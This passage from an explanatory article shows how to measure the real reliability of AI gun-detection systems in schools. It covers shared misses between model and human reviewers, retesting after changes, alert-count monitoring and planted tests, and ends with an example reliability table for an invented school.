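Suppose 100 of 1,000 guns are mostly hidden. The model and the person each miss 80 of these and 20 of the 900 that are easier to see, so each misses 10% of all the guns. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, they both miss 64 of the hidden guns (80% × 80%) and fewer than one of the others. About 6.4% of the guns get past both, over six times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

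In general, the share that both miss is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ + covariance

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two average miss rates. The covariance measures how far the two chances of a miss rise and fall together from one gun to the next. Here it is 0.054, so it accounts for most of the joint misses. A tester can avoid estimating it by showing the same guns to the model and the person and counting how many both miss.

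When the reviewer sees only flagged images, as in the five-step chain, shared difficulty affects the confirmation rate instead. A reviewer who recognises 98% of guns in clear test pictures may confirm far fewer in flagged images that show only the dark end of a barrel behind a jacket. Testers should therefore measure the reviewer's confirmation rate on guns the model flagged, mixed with the model's usual false alarms.

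Human reviewers can also accept a model's false alarm. The inspector general found that the Kenwood alert was based on the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an object extending slightly beyond the fingers. According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability of a gun, and Omnilert's reviewers passed the image on. A reviewer who sees such a high score may be more inclined to agree with it. The district's staff rejected the same alert, so reviewers don't always repeat the model's error. Still, a second camera angle would be a more independent check than another person viewing the same image.

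### When an estimate expires

A detection rate describes the system as it was when tested, so the operator should repeat the relevant tests after any change to the software, threshold, cameras, reviewers or response procedure. The tester can skip the steps that come before the change. For example, a new rule about who calls the police doesn't affect the model's detection rate. A software update, however, also affects the steps after it. If the new version flags more half-hidden guns, the reviewers will get harder pictures and may confirm a smaller share of them.

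For a software update, the tester can run the old and new versions on the same stored video and compare them clip by clip. Suppose the old version finds the gun in 180 of 200 clips and the new one in 182. The new version could have found the gun in 14 clips where the old one missed it, but missed it in 12 where the old one found it. If most of those 12 were filmed in poor light, the new version may be worse at night. Stored clips are little use for testing a new camera because the old cameras recorded them, so someone has to carry a test gun past the new camera.

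Some changes are unplanned, such as trees growing, a lamp failing, or students starting to carry a new kind of water bottle. The number of alerts can reveal such changes. If a system normally produces 10 alerts a day, independently and at a steady rate, a day with 20 or more and a day with 2 or fewer each have a 0.3% chance. An operator who investigates both would do so about twice a year by chance alone. Too few alerts deserve as much attention as too many, since a dirty lens can greatly reduce the number of alerts from a camera.

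An opponent who has learned to avoid detection won't show up in the alert count, so the operator also needs regular planted tests, including some with new hiding places. Suppose a model detects 90% of visible guns, and a tester plants ten a month and orders a full retest whenever the model finds six or fewer. If the detection rate stayed at 90%, chance alone would trigger a retest about once in six and a half years. If the rate fell to 60%, there would be a 62% chance of triggering a retest in the first month and an 85% chance within two.

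Some events should trigger an immediate retest, such as staff finding a weapon that the monitor missed or someone publishing a way to fool the product. News coverage can also reveal a weakness. After the Antioch shooting, anyone could read that the detector ran on only a quarter of the school's cameras. Schools with similar gaps should have assumed from then on that attackers might know to look for them.

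### A complete reliability statement

The table below shows what a buyer would need to know, using an invented school as an example. Volunteers with replica guns ran 150 tests. In 100 of them, the volunteer carried the gun openly for 60 seconds before a simulated first shot. In the other 50, the gun stayed in a bag until two seconds before the shot.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Software version 4.2, threshold 0.6, on 45 of the school's 60 cameras |
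| Targets | Handguns and rifles, including replicas |
| Success | Staff start locking classroom doors before the first simulated shot |
| Definition of visible | At least 30 pixels long for at least one second |
| Test conditions | Random places and times after lessons; police knew the dates, but reviewers did not |
| Openly carried gun, by step | In view in 80 of 100 tests, visible in 72, flagged in 66, confirmed in 62, in time in 54 |
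| System rate, openly carried gun | 54%, with a 95% lower bound of 45% |
| System rate, gun hidden in a bag | 0 of 50, with a 95% upper bound of 6% |
| Model alone | 66 of 72 visible guns, or 92%, with a 95% lower bound of 84% |
| Shared misses | A person watching the same video missed 7 of the 72 visible guns, including 5 of the model's 6 misses |
| False alarms | In 90 school days, 900 initial flags, 36 alerts to the school and 1 police call, none for a real or replica gun |
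| Discarded flags | A second reviewer checked all 864 and found no guns |
| Not tested | Crowded corridors, darkness, guns disguised as other objects |
| Testers | An outside firm with no stake in the product |
| Expiry | After 12 months, after any change to the system or its procedures, or when the model flags six or fewer of a month's ten visible test guns |

Although the vendor could truthfully advertise the 92%, the school should plan on 54% for an intruder who walks in with a gun in hand, and on no protection from a student who keeps one in a backpack. To stop the student, the school would need something that works before the gun comes out, such as a bag search at the entrance.
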